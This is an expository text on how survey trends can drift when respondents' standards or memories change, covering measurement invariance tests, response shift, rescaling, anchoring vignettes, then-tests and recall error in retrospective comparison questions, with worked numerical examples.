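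Other depression studies fit this account, though they don't prove it. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* reports full invariance for an eight-question scale across assessments at 2, 4, 6 and 12 months. With the baseline assessment included, only the basic pattern of questions held. In *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment*, a study of adolescents in hospital, the loadings of the patients' questionnaire changed over time, and the clinicians' scale didn't keep even its basic pattern. The failures cluster around the start of a study or treatment, which is the point treatment studies most need to compare against.

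Most researchers don't test whether a questionnaire works the same way over time (measurement invariance). According to *Time and gender measurement invariance in the modified Calderon depression scale*, only 2 of the 17 studies in a meta-analysis of how depression changes in the general population had tested for it, and none of the 20 studies in a review of depressive symptoms in children and adolescents had.

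### Drift that the test cannot find

A scale's bias can drift over time even if the scale passes the test at every level, because the test only detects questions that shift differently from one another.

Take the mood scale again and let people become more generous in rating themselves, without any change in how they feel. The intercept for "cheerful" rises by 0.6, the one for "calm" by 0.4 and the one for "interested" by 0.2. These shifts are all 0.4 times the loadings. The average answers become 6.6, 5.9 and 6.7, which are exactly the averages that the survey would have collected if mood had really risen by 0.4 and nobody had become more generous. The covariances are the same in both cases as well. In symbols, with c for the size of the drift,

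(intercept + c × loading) + loading × mood = intercept + loading × (mood + c)

The model with equal loadings and equal intercepts fits perfectly at any sample size, and a researcher will report that average mood has risen by 0.4 standard deviations.

A shift in how people answer can be hard to detect even if it isn't exactly proportional to the loadings. If people add 0.4 to every answer, for example, the best-fitting change in mood is 0.34, and the model's predictions are off by 0.11 for "cheerful", 0.06 for "calm" and 0.23 for "interested". A large survey might detect the error for "interested". If all three loadings were equal, adding the same amount to every answer would be undetectable, and scale designers tend to keep questions with similar, high loadings.

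A scale with ten questions can drift in ten independent ways, and the test can detect nine of them. It can't detect a shift shared by all the answers, because that looks the same as a change in the thing being measured. Adding questions makes it easier to catch a change in the meaning of a single word, but it doesn't help with a cause that affects all the answers together. If depression carries less stigma than it used to, for example, people may admit more readily to every symptom on the list, just as Pepper worried that stigma shaped teenagers' reports of drug use. Three weeks of therapy may also teach patients to take a milder view of all their symptoms. The result from Nolte and colleagues gives good grounds to think that no single question distorted the patients' improvement much, but it cannot rule out that patients came to judge all their symptoms more mildly.

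### Is invariance necessary at all?

Psychologists usually hold that comparing averages without scalar invariance is a mistake, whether the comparison is between groups or over time. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues take this view in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*. Bart Meuleman and colleagues have defended it for international surveys of values, arguing that differences in scores should come from differences between people, not differences in measurement.

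The statisticians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke reject the requirement of scalar invariance, which they say amounts to assuming that all the questions show the same difference between groups once their loadings are taken into account. If the differences vary, researchers can still average them, just as medical researchers routinely report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others. Robitzsch and Lüdtke admit that the average then depends on which questions the scale contains and their weights. They don't think this matters much when the scale is fixed, because a different set of questions would measure something slightly different anyway. They also find the idea of "true differences" circular, since the underlying quantity is estimated from the same answers it is supposed to explain.

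They are especially critical of partial invariance. In a study of many countries, Poland might be compared with Germany on one set of questions and with Austria on another. In a long survey, one set of questions could link the 1990s to the 2000s, and another could link the 2000s to the 2010s. They would rather fit a model with equal parameters to all groups, even though they know the model is wrong, because then every comparison uses the same questions.

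Christian Welzel and colleagues, who work on international surveys of values, object to the requirement for another reason. In a country where the average answer is close to the top of the rating scale, people have little room to answer higher, so their answers vary less and correlate less. The loadings then differ from those in other countries, and the questionnaire fails the test, even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. Welzel and colleagues add that failing the test does not seem to stop country scores from predicting what they should.

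The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't make a trend valid. People near the top of a scale can't raise their answers much when their lives improve, so the reported rise flattens out while the true rise continues, which is drift whatever the cause. Good prediction across countries is also weak evidence that a measure tracks change over time. Countries usually differ far more from one another than any one of them changes in a decade, so a moderate drift would barely change the correlations.

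Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument is stronger, as an example from Verdam and colleagues suggests. Suppose cancer patients report a larger drop in pain than in their other physical symptoms. They may have got used to the pain and now give the same sensation a lower rating, or they may have received painkillers. The pain question fails the test in both cases because its ratings changed more than the others, but in the second case the patients really are in less pain. On a scale meant to cover a range of complaints, such a difference between questions can be a finding, and a researcher who sets the pain question aside removes part of the improvement.

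The argument frees someone defending a trend from having to show that the questions move together, but it provides no evidence that each question's bias is constant. If those biases drift, the average generally drifts too.

In the more recent *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt calls invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison. Bratt used answers about social and political trust from the European Social Survey, covering 39 countries, 11 measurement occasions and 546,954 respondents. Simple country averages were practically the same as scores from a factor model that allowed small departures from invariance. But both sets of scores come from the same answers, so if Europeans had started giving higher ratings on every trust question without trusting more, both would have risen together.

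In causal terms, invariance means that the year affects people's answers only through the underlying quantity. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* argues for treating this as a claim about the world, with consequences for psychological theory, rather than as a routine check before comparing averages. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) argues that the standard test doesn't show why invariance fails, and suggests that this may be one reason so few people run it. A researcher who has a specific cause in mind can add it to the model. Suppose a publicity campaign urged people to talk about their sleep problems. A model that includes whether each person saw the campaign can show whether those who did report more trouble sleeping than their other answers would predict. But if the campaign made people franker about every symptom, the same model would make those who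 saw it look more depressed.

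## When people's standards move

A patient with chronic back pain rates it 5 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). The patient later has renal colic, the extreme pain that a kidney stone can cause. Afterwards the back hurts exactly as much as before, but the patient rates it 3, because the worst pain they can imagine is now much worse. Someone who saw only the two ratings would record a two-point improvement, though only the patient's standard has changed. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) use this example to explain response shift in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*.

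### Where the idea came from

In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied attempts to reform organisations, distinguished three types of change. Suppose employees rate how well their team cooperates before and after a training course. The team may really cooperate better, which is alpha change. The employees may now expect more of a team before they call its cooperation good, which is beta change. Or they may now see open disagreement as part of cooperating, so they are rating something different, which is gamma change.

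George Howard and colleagues coined the term "response shift" in 1979, after a training programme meant to make people less dogmatic. On average, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic at the end than at the start, yet in interviews they called the programme beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants' standards for judging their own dogmatism had changed during the programme.

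In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz brought these ideas into medicine, where patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes reported a stable or even improving quality of life. They listed three ways the meaning of a self-rating can change. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard, as in the back pain example. Economists call much the same thing rescaling. Reprioritization is a change in what matters to a person. After a car crash that leaves lasting damage, friends may come to count for more in someone's quality of life than physical fitness. Reconceptualization is a change in how a person defines what is being rated, as when someone who has been through depression starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

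Recalibration always biases a trend, but whether reprioritization does depends on what the question is meant to measure. If researchers want to know how good people's lives are by their present priorities, a crash victim who now cares most about friends is giving the right answer. The same answer would mislead researchers who want to track physical recovery.

Vanier and colleagues define response shift more broadly, as occurring whenever the change in scores is not fully explained by change in what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Recalibration and the other two are possible causes. For a group's average score, this is almost the definition of drift. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, treat such unexplained change as necessary but not sufficient for response shift, because it can have other causes. For example, patients who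 become franker about their symptoms would produce it without changing their standards.

### Reading the kinds off a questionnaire

In 2005 Frans Oort turned the typology into a statistical procedure that assigns a meaning to each part of the factor model that changes between two waves. The assignments below follow *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*.

| What changes between waves | Kind of response shift | Possible example |
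|---|---|---|
| The intercept | Uniform recalibration | People rate every level of tiredness half a point lower than before |
| The error variance | Nonuniform recalibration | The steps of the scale stretch, so answers bunch together |
| The size of the loading | Reprioritization | Friendships reflect overall quality of life more closely |
| The loading goes from zero to some other value, or back | Reconceptualization | Exhaustion becomes part of mental health |

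The labels in the table are less certain than they look. Suppose a group of patients all go through something like renal colic, and afterwards every answer to a pain question shrinks to 0.6 of what it would have been. If the question had an intercept of 4, a loading of 1.5 and an error standard deviation of 1, these become 2.4, 0.9 and 0.6. Oort's procedure would report both kinds of recalibration and a reprioritization, although the patients' priorities are unchanged and only what they count as the top of the scale has changed. Sébille and colleagues warn that the procedure can mislabel reprioritization as nonuniform recalibration, and the reverse.

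The procedure also assumes that most people shift the same way. If half the patients become stricter by 0.6 points and the other half more lenient by 0.6, the intercept stays the same, but the error variance rises by 0.36. The trend in the average is correct, but the share of patients above a cut-off may be wrong. Like any test of invariance, the procedure can't detect a shift that all the questions share.

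Some researchers measure priorities more directly. In one interview method, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, people name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going and divide 100 points among them by importance. Repeating the interview later shows whether the areas or the points have changed. But people can forget an area they named last time, or leave it out because it has stopped being a problem. And because the points must add up to 100, people can't give more to one area without giving less to another.

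### Shifting and stretching

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write the effect of moving standards as

report = (feeling − k) ÷ d

The feeling is a person's satisfaction with life, measured in the units of the first wave, when k is 0 and d is 1. In later waves, k is the satisfaction level at the bottom of the scale, and d is the number of first-wave units in one step. If people's idea of the best possible life improves while their idea of the worst stays the same, the scale stretches. For example, if d rises from 1 to 1.1, someone with a feeling of 8 reports 7.3. If both ends of the scale instead move up by 2, the scale shifts, and the same person reports 6.

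For the back pain patient, no pain is still 0, so k is 0 and d is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67. A 10 now means almost 17 on the old scale. If the pain had really risen from 5 to 6 on the old scale, the patient would have reported 3.6, and the doctor would still have seen an apparent improvement.

This is the straight-line reporting function again, with a = −k ÷ d and b = 1 ÷ d. A shift lowers everyone's answer by the same amount, but a stretch lowers high answers more than low ones. A stretch with d = 1.1 lowers an answer of 8 by about 0.7 points and an answer of 3 by about 0.3, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 4.5. A researcher studying inequality in happiness would find that it had fallen, even though nobody's feelings had changed.

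When Prati and Senik asked people directly, most said they had noticed some change in what they mean by 0 and by 10. That suggests rescaling is real, but it doesn't show how large it is. A single later answer can't show the size either, since a person who goes from 8 to 7 may feel worse, may have raised k to 1, or may have raised d to about 1.14.

### Re-rating the starting point

Howard and colleagues' solution was the then-test. After the programme or treatment, people rate how they are now and then immediately rate how they were before it. Both ratings should use their current standards. The difference between the original starting score and the re-rated one measures the recalibration, and the difference between the current score and the re-rated one measures the real change.

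Suppose someone rated their wellbeing 5 before treatment and rates it 4 now, but looking back, re-rates the starting point as 3. The ordinary comparison shows a one-point loss, while the then-test, which compares the two ratings made now, shows a one-point gain. If the person's scale has only shifted, a point is the same size as before and the real gain is 1. If the scale has stretched so that each point now covers 1.67 old points, the real gain is 1.67. The then-test can therefore show the direction of the change without showing its size.

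This depends on people using the same standards for both of today's ratings and remembering their earlier state accurately. Sébille and colleagues list several other reasons why people might lower their starting point in retrospect. People may want to justify the effort they put in or please the researchers. They may also infer their earlier state from their present one, a habit that psychologists call an implicit theory of change. A trainee who believes that courses work and has just finished one concludes that they must have been worse beforehand. That would produce a gain in Howard's design even if the course had taught nothing.

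*Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)* reports that dentures improved the quality of life of patients without teeth if judged against the patients' later re-ratings of their starting point, but had no effect if judged against their original ratings. The researchers trusted the re-ratings, arguing that getting dentures is a memorable event and that only three months had passed. They conceded that patients might have rated their earlier quality of life too low because they expected good dentures to help. The short interval makes forgetting less likely, but it doesn't prevent expectations from biasing the re-ratings.

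Memory errors and changes in standards can also occur together. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes an imagined conversation between a doctor and a man who had a prostate operation six months ago. He rates his health 5 out of 10 and remembers it as a 9 before, because he "wasn't this bad". According to his file, he rated it 3 at the time. His health has therefore improved by two points if we use the original rating, or worsened by four if we use the remembered one. The doctor's notes show that he had been very anxious, which he had forgotten, but he insists that his other symptoms are worse now and that he hadn't known how bad they could get. His remembered 9 reflects both forgetting and a new standard, and we can't tell from the rating how much each contributed.

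In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) studied how people arrive at their then-test answers and concluded that re-rating replaces some biases with others. Re-rating is still useful as a check. When the original and re-rated starting points lead to the same conclusion, moving standards are unlikely to have produced it. When they disagree, as with the dentures, only evidence from outside the questionnaire can show which is right.

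### Rarer problems, wider definitions

People's standards can move even without a major event in their lives, because the things they are judging become more or less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a thousand coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share was 50 percent in the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6 percent. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgments hadn't changed.

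The effect persisted in further experiments. Students widened their idea of blue even when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed the category. As threatening faces became rare, students also began to see more neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

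Surveys often ask people whether they have experienced a problem, and this kind of widening would hide some of the problem's decline. Suppose that how badly people are treated at work follows a normal distribution, and that they report a problem if their treatment is more than one standard deviation worse than the initial average. At first, about 15.9 percent report one. If treatment improves by half a standard deviation and nobody's standards change, 6.7 percent will. But if people also lower their threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation, 10.6 percent will, and the survey will show a fall of 5.3 percentage points instead of 9.2.

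When people's standards shift with their circumstances, the resulting drift always runs against the true trend, which makes it easier to handle than most. If it is the only drift, the true decline is at least as large as the reported one, and the reported direction is right as long as standards move less than circumstances do.

People's standards may well move more outside the laboratory than in it. Levari and colleagues note that a 1960 Webster's dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while the word can now cover asking people where they are from. This broader definition could make reported aggression rise while attacks fall. Whether that is an error depends on whether researchers want to measure aggression as people understood it in 1960 or as they understand it now.

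It is uncertain how well findings about judging dots carry over to surveys. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the task online, with usable data from 51 participants, and found that the effect depends on feedback. Without feedback, people widened the category "blue" as blue dots became rare. When the computer told them after each dot whether they had been right, they became stricter and called fewer dots blue. Survey respondents don't hear whether their answers were correct, so their situation is closer to the version without feedback, in which the category widens.

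The effect may also depend on what people are judging. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which the effect seems to appear for judgments of women's body size but not men's, and they suspect social norms play a part. So people may not judge every problem more strictly as it becomes rarer.

### How people use a life satisfaction scale

Researchers can also ask people what their numbers mean. Mark Fabian, Caspar Kaiser and colleagues interviewed 100 people in the United Kingdom for *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*. Participants rated their lives, then spent 30 to 60 minutes explaining the rating. Most answers made sense, and people with better lives generally gave higher numbers. People's rankings of possible lives also seemed fairly stable over time. The problems arose when they turned their judgments into numbers.

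Many of the interviewees in practice treated 8 as the top of the scale. They were reluctant to say 10 because life could always be better in some way, even when they couldn't think how. Average life satisfaction in the UK was already 7.5 in the year to March 2019, so the scale may have little room left to show improvements. People near their personal ceiling who become happier are likely to give the same answer, which then represents a higher level of happiness than before.

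One woman with severe long COVID rated her life a 7. She was working part-time again and could walk her dog for 20 minutes, and a 10 would have meant being able to run a local half marathon. She said she would have given herself "a 7 or 8" in 2019, when she ran half marathons regularly and a 9 or 10 had to do with finishing her PhD. She called the two scales "totally different" and said her life had been much more satisfying before. By her present standards, her running in 2019 would have earned about a 10. If she had answered 7 in both years, a panel survey would show no change, although her account implies a fall of about three points.

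A case like this is strong evidence that rescaling can be large, but no evidence of how common it is. Fabian and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, not to represent the population, and very few had recently been through a major shock. She may also remember 2019 as better than it was.

The interviews also revealed a slower source of drift. When judging their lives, 38 percent of people thought about the present and 12 percent about their whole lives, and the whole-life view was especially common among the elderly. Some older people said they would give a lower number if they considered only the present, because their health was failing or their friends were dying. Someone who stays in a panel for thirty years may therefore shift from rating their present to rating their whole life, even if the questionnaire stays the same.

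### Vignettes and calibration questions

If standards differ between people or years, one remedy is to have everyone rate the same thing. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed short descriptions of invented people, called anchoring vignettes, which respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone reads the same description, any difference in its ratings must come from the raters. King and colleagues developed the method mainly to compare people, but a survey can also repeat the same vignettes in every wave.

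Two vignettes are enough to find k and d. Suppose respondents rate one invented person's life 4 and another's 9 in the first wave, and rate the same lives 2.4 and 6.4 some years later. The gap has shrunk from 5 to 4, so d is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, and k is 4 − 1.25 × 2.4, or 1. If the respondents' average rating of their own lives fell from 6 to 5.6, their feelings actually rose by two points, from 6 to 1.25 × 5.6 + 1, or 8.

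The correction depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone takes the description of an invented person to refer to the same state. Response consistency means that people rate that person by the same standards as themselves. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell, 2011) found that both assumptions failed for older people in England who rated their thinking and physical functioning. To test equivalence, the researchers checked whether different kinds of people saw the same distance between two vignettes. To test consistency, they used objective measures of people's abilities to work out how they were rating themselves. A weaker test did not reject consistency for thinking, but this gives the correction little support because it needs both assumptions to hold.

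The assumptions behind vignettes are harder to meet over time. A description of a comfortable life written in 1990 may read as a modest one in 2020. Personal experience can also change how people read a vignette, as Sébille and colleagues imply when they warn about vignettes that describe health states people don't know about. A patient who has had renal colic understands a vignette about it better than before, so the method is weakest after the kind of event that changes people's standards. *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data* (Paccagnella and Guidolin, 2023) examines whether it matters if people rate themselves before or after the vignettes, and if they have taken part in the panel before.

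Questions like the one about the dark circle, which Benjamin and colleagues call calibration questions, serve the same purpose. The researchers use a handful of them to estimate each person's shifter, which is where on the scale their answers centre, and stretcher, which is how widely their answers spread out. Both vary considerably between people and are related to demographics. The average answer could therefore drift as a population grows older or better educated, even if no individual changes how they use the scale.

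A circle's darkness can't go out of date the way a description of an invented person can, but it is less closely related to what the survey measures. The back pain patient would presumably rate the circle the same as before the kidney stone, since only their standard for pain has changed, so the calibration would miss the change. Questions about circles can detect a general change in how people use numbers, such as a growing reluctance to say 10, but not a change in standards for one part of life. A survey meant to detect both needs vignettes as well.

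### When standards are likely to hold still

The safest questions ask for a quantity in a unit that people don't define for themselves. "How difficult is it to climb a flight of stairs?" leaves the respondent to decide what counts as difficult, and Vanier and colleagues consider such questions especially prone to response shift. Even a question that sounds factual can depend on the respondent's own standard. *A 'short walk' is longer before radiotherapy than afterwards* gives an example in its title, and asking about minutes or metres would remove most of the problem. Units don't help, though, if people change what they count. People reporting their weekly working hours may change their minds about whether answering email on the sofa is work.

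A short interval between survey waves protects only against gradual changes in people's standards. Students in Levari's study began counting more shades as blue within a single sitting, and an afternoon with a kidney stone can change what someone considers severe pain. Events between waves therefore matter more than the number of months, and a comparison across five uneventful years may be safer than one between the weeks before and after a diagnosis.

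In a survey of a whole population, changing standards bias the trend mainly when many people's circumstances change at once. Suppose that 10 percent of respondents in every wave have had a kidney stone and rate all their other pain two points lower as a result. The average is then 0.2 points too low in every wave, so the trend is unaffected. If the share rises to 12 percent, the average drops by a further 0.04 points, which hardly any survey could detect. A war or a pandemic can bias the trend much more, because it can move most people's standards in the same direction between waves. The same problem arises in a study that follows patients through surgery, because everyone in the sample has had the operation by the second rating.

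## Asking people to compare now with a fixed past year

If people's standards change between survey waves, researchers can ask people to make the comparison themselves. Instead of asking how satisfied people are in both 2019 and 2025, they can ask in 2025 how much better or worse people's lives are than in 2019. As in the then-test, people judge both years by their current standards, but their judgment of 2019 is a retrospective report, so it depends on memory.

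A fixed-base question has people compare the present with the same past year in every wave ("compared with 2019"). A rolling-base question has them compare it with a set interval back ("compared with a year ago"). In these examples, the fixed-base comparison spans six years in 2025 and sixteen in 2035, while the rolling-base comparison always spans one year.

### What a fixed-base answer measures

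Suppose people rate both the present and the base year on today's scale. By the shift-and-stretch equation, today's k and d apply to both ratings:

rating of the present = (feeling now − k) ÷ d

rating of the base year = (feeling then − k) ÷ d − recall error

The recall error is the amount by which people place the past too low, and it may depend on how long ago the base year was. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

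fixed-base answer = (feeling now − feeling then) ÷ d + recall error

Subtracting the past rating from the current one removes a shift of the scale (k) but not a stretch (d). Someone who gives a single answer to "how much better or worse?" does this subtraction in their head, and the same formula applies if they use the same steps.

For example, suppose a person's true satisfaction is 6 in 2019, 7 in 2022 and 8 in 2025, and they remember 2019 perfectly. Their true gain since 2019 is 1 point in 2022 and 2 points in 2025.

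| What happens to the scale between 2022 and 2025 | Present-tense ratings in 2019, 2022 and 2025 | Gains since 2019 from those ratings | Fixed-base answers in 2022 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, 7, 8 | 1, then 2 | 1, then 2 |
| It shifts up by 1 | 6, 7, 7 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| It stretches, and d rises from 1 to 1.25 | 6, 7, 6.4 | 1, then 0.4 | 1, then 1.6 |

The stretch distorts answers to the fixed-base question less because it shrinks only the gain of 2, whereas in the present-tense rating it shrinks the whole 8. The fixed-base question still understates the progress between 2022 and 2025, as 0.6 instead of 1. It can even show a decline when life has improved. If satisfaction had risen only to 7.1 by 2025, the true gain since 2019 would have grown from 1 to 1.1, but the person would have reported a gain of 1 in 2022 and 0.88 in 2025. Both answers correctly indicate that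 life is better than in 2019, but together they wrongly suggest that it got worse after 2022.

Like any other bias, recall error cancels between waves only if it stays the same. If people rate 2019 too low by 0.3 after three years and by 0.5 after six, the error adds 0.2 to the reported rise between those waves. A trend measured against a fixed year is therefore valid only if recall error has stopped growing, even though that year is further in the past at each wave.

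### Comparing with a year ago

A rolling-base question avoids that problem because the lag stays the same:

rolling-base answer = (feeling now − feeling a year ago) ÷ d + recall error at one year

If people misremember last year by the same amount every time, their yearly answers show correctly whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down, at least while the scale doesn't stretch. But adding up the answers to find the total change also adds up the bias. If people place the past 0.12 points too low, the sum of ten yearly answers includes 1.2 points of improvement that never happened. After ten years, a question comparing now with the fixed starting year would include the 0.12 only once, as long as the error doesn't depend on how far back people are asked to remember.

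Random sampling error also builds up in a chain, but more slowly. With independent samples and a standard error of 0.06 in each answer, the standard error of the ten-step total is 0.19.

Chaining does have an advantage when the scale stretches. In the example above, a question that always looked back three years would have produced answers of 1 and 0.8, which add up to 1.8. This is closer to the true change of 2 than the fixed-base answer of 1.6, because people report each gain on the scale they use at the time, so later stretching doesn't shrink the earlier gains.

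A survey that asks people to compare now with both last year and a fixed past year can estimate the recall error. Suppose ten yearly answers add up to 3.2, while the fixed-year answer after ten years is 2.12. If the scale hasn't stretched and the error is the same however far back people look, the yearly total contains the error ten times and the fixed-year answer contains it once. The difference of 1.08 is nine times the error, so the error is 0.12.

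### How people rebuild the past

People rarely have a record of how they felt in a given year, so they have to work it out. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that they start from how they are now, which is easy to observe, and then ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed. Their answer depends on an implicit theory, a belief about whether a quality stays the same or changes. Someone who believes that political views are stable will remember having held today's views, while a trainee who assumes that courses work will remember having been worse before the course.

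A 1984 study by Ross and Michael Conway shows the effect of the second kind of belief. The researchers randomly assigned students who had applied for a study skills course to either the course or a waiting list. All of the students rated their skills at the start. When they later tried to recall those ratings, the ones who had taken the course remembered them as lower than they had been, while the ones on the waiting list showed no systematic error. The course had not raised students' grades. Ordinary forgetting would have affected both groups, so it would not explain the difference. The course may also have changed students' standards for good studying, but they were trying to recall their earlier ratings, which hadn't changed.

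People can be just as wrong when they believe a trait is stable. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compares lay beliefs with long-term data and finds that people underestimated the net change in all five main personality traits. People with these beliefs would presumably report too little change if asked to compare themselves with a past year.

The two kinds of theory distort a trend in different ways. If people believe in stability and pull their memory of the base year a third of the way towards the present, they report every true gain at two-thirds of its size, however long ago the base year was. This bias is proportional, so it leaves growth rates and direction intact. If they instead believe that life gets 0.05 points better every year whatever happens, they add 0.15 to the fixed-base answer after three years and 0.5 after ten, so the bias drifts.

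Present mood also affects memory. Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?* describes earlier work by Prati and Senik in which people chose a chart to show how their satisfaction had changed over time. People who were currently satisfied tended to choose a line that rose continuously, and dissatisfied people tended to choose one with dips. The article also reports that about half of 20,269 members of a British household panel from 1997 to 2009 correctly recalled how their satisfaction compared with the year before. Guessing among "more", "less" and "the same" would be right about a third of the time, so people remembered only a little. The true share may be somewhat higher than half, because someone who correctly reported being happier counts as wrong if they had also become a stricter rater and so gave the same rating as the year before.

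### Recall set against answers given at the time

Panel surveys offer the cleanest comparison between what people recall and what they first reported when the past event is a fact, such as a vote, because people's standards for what counts as a vote don't change. Researchers have asked people how they voted shortly after an election and then asked the same people again years later. People who have since changed party often recall having voted for the party they now prefer. If 20 percent of voters have switched and a quarter of them misremember in this way, a survey that relies on recalled votes will find that only 15 percent switched. People assume their party loyalty is stable, so their errors in recall hide change.

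The evidence on public opinion is different because people have to estimate what others thought. *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (Mastroianni and Dana, 2022) compared such estimates with poll results. According to Mastroianni's own account in Experimental History, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, 943 Americans each saw 20 of 51 poll questions and guessed how the public had answered in the earliest and latest years available. The average guess overstated the change on 57 percent of the questions, understated it on 20 percent and got the direction wrong on another 20 percent. For example, people thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, but it had fallen.

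Older people did no better than younger ones, even about decades they had lived through, which suggests that neither group was relying on memory. Mastroianni and Dana found that people overstated shifts in the direction they considered liberal, as if they had started from a general picture of a conservative past.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed the same data along with two other American studies and reached a much more favourable conclusion. The average perceived change and the actual change correlated at about 0.7 across topics. Of the people who thought an attitude had changed, 70 percent got the direction right. Almost everyone was at least somewhat sensitive to which attitudes had changed more.

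The two teams hardly disagree about the data. Mastroianni and Dana judged people on whether they got the size of a change right, while Vartanova and colleagues consider direction and ranking a fairer test. For a survey trend, size is usually the relevant standard if the reader wants to know how much has changed. The high correlation also comes from comparing dozens of topics. People can know that views on gay marriage moved more than views on gun control without being able to tell, from one wave to the next, how far either has moved since 2019.

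### The moral decline that present-tense answers don't show

The two kinds of question give the most conflicting results on morality. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 American survey questions from 1949 to 2019 about whether people's morality had changed. On 84 percent of them, most respondents said it had declined, and the share saying so stayed about the same over the seventy years. But when surveys asked about other people's morality at the time of the interview, the answers hardly changed. Across 107 such questions from 1965 to 2020, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation on average.

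The present-tense answers could be the wrong ones. If people had become less demanding as behaviour got worse, the ratings would also stay flat. Mastroianni and Gilbert raise this objection, noting that Los Angeles drivers might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022. They reply that most of their questions asked about specific acts, such as whether someone had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. The meaning of "mugged" can't have changed enough to hide decades of decline, so here the answers to the repeated present-tense questions are more believable than the comparisons with the past.

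Their experiments also show how the recall error changes as the base year gets further away. In 2020 they asked 698 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times. The average was 4.39 for 2020, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.91 for 2000. If morality had not changed, people overrated 2010 by 0.37 points and 2000 by 0.52, so the error grew less over the second ten years than over the first.

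Suppose a survey had asked people in 2010 and 2020 to compare the present with 2000, that nothing had actually changed, and that the error in their answers depends only on how many years back they are comparing. The answers would have been −0.37 in 2010 and −0.52 in 2020, a false further decline of 0.15. If the survey had instead asked both times for a comparison with ten years earlier, it would have recorded −0.37 twice. That series correctly shows that the rate of change was constant, but anyone who added the two answers to get the total change since 2000 would find a decline of 0.74.

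The direction of the error depends on the subject. In another of these experiments, participants rated people in general as 0.36 points less moral in 2020 than in 2005, but rated those who had been in their own lives in both years as 0.23 points more moral. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the past looks better because people hear mostly bad news about strangers and because bad memories fade faster than good ones. By contrast, people usually underestimate how satisfied they used to be with their own lives. A researcher therefore can't apply a correction estimated for one topic to another.

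### Two memory tests

Prati and Senik ran two tests of recall error for their correction method. Like the then-test, the method treats the difference between an earlier rating and a later recollection as a change of scale. This works only after subtracting the part of the difference caused by memory error.

In the first test, just over 1,600 Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10 on 3 January 2024 and, about two weeks later, rated how their lives had been two weeks earlier. The average person's idea of the best possible life can hardly change in two weeks, so any difference should come from memory. The recalled rating was on average 0.12 points lower than the original, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.17. Over a chain of ten answers, the estimated error would grow to 1.2 points, but the right correction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7.

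Prati and Senik cite unpublished results from a similar exercise that Farid Anvari ran in several countries. In Western countries the recalled ratings were 0.13 too low, almost the same as in the American test. In South Africa, the only large sample from outside the West, the gap was about 0.45, based on 293 people. With a gap that size, ten chained answers would contain 4.5 points of false improvement on a 0-to-10 scale. Prati and Senik advise against using their figure outside Western countries. It isn't safe to use for other feelings either, because even the usual direction of the error isn't settled there. Anvari, Moeck and colleagues, in *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, argue against the long-held assumption that people generally overestimate past emotions.

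The second test checked whether the error grows as people recall further back. It used income because income doesn't depend on people's standards. In March 2025, 557 British people reported what their monthly income had been one and two years earlier, in £500 brackets, and the researchers compared these reports with the answers the same people had given in 2024 and 2023. The average error was statistically the same for both years, differing by only 0.03 of a bracket.

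Prati and Senik take this as support for a constant recall error, and they apply it to comparisons going back five years. But a survey may ask a fixed-base question for decades, and the test covers only two recall distances, which differ by one year. It also doesn't compare recall over one year with recall over two weeks, the interval at which they measured the error for life satisfaction.

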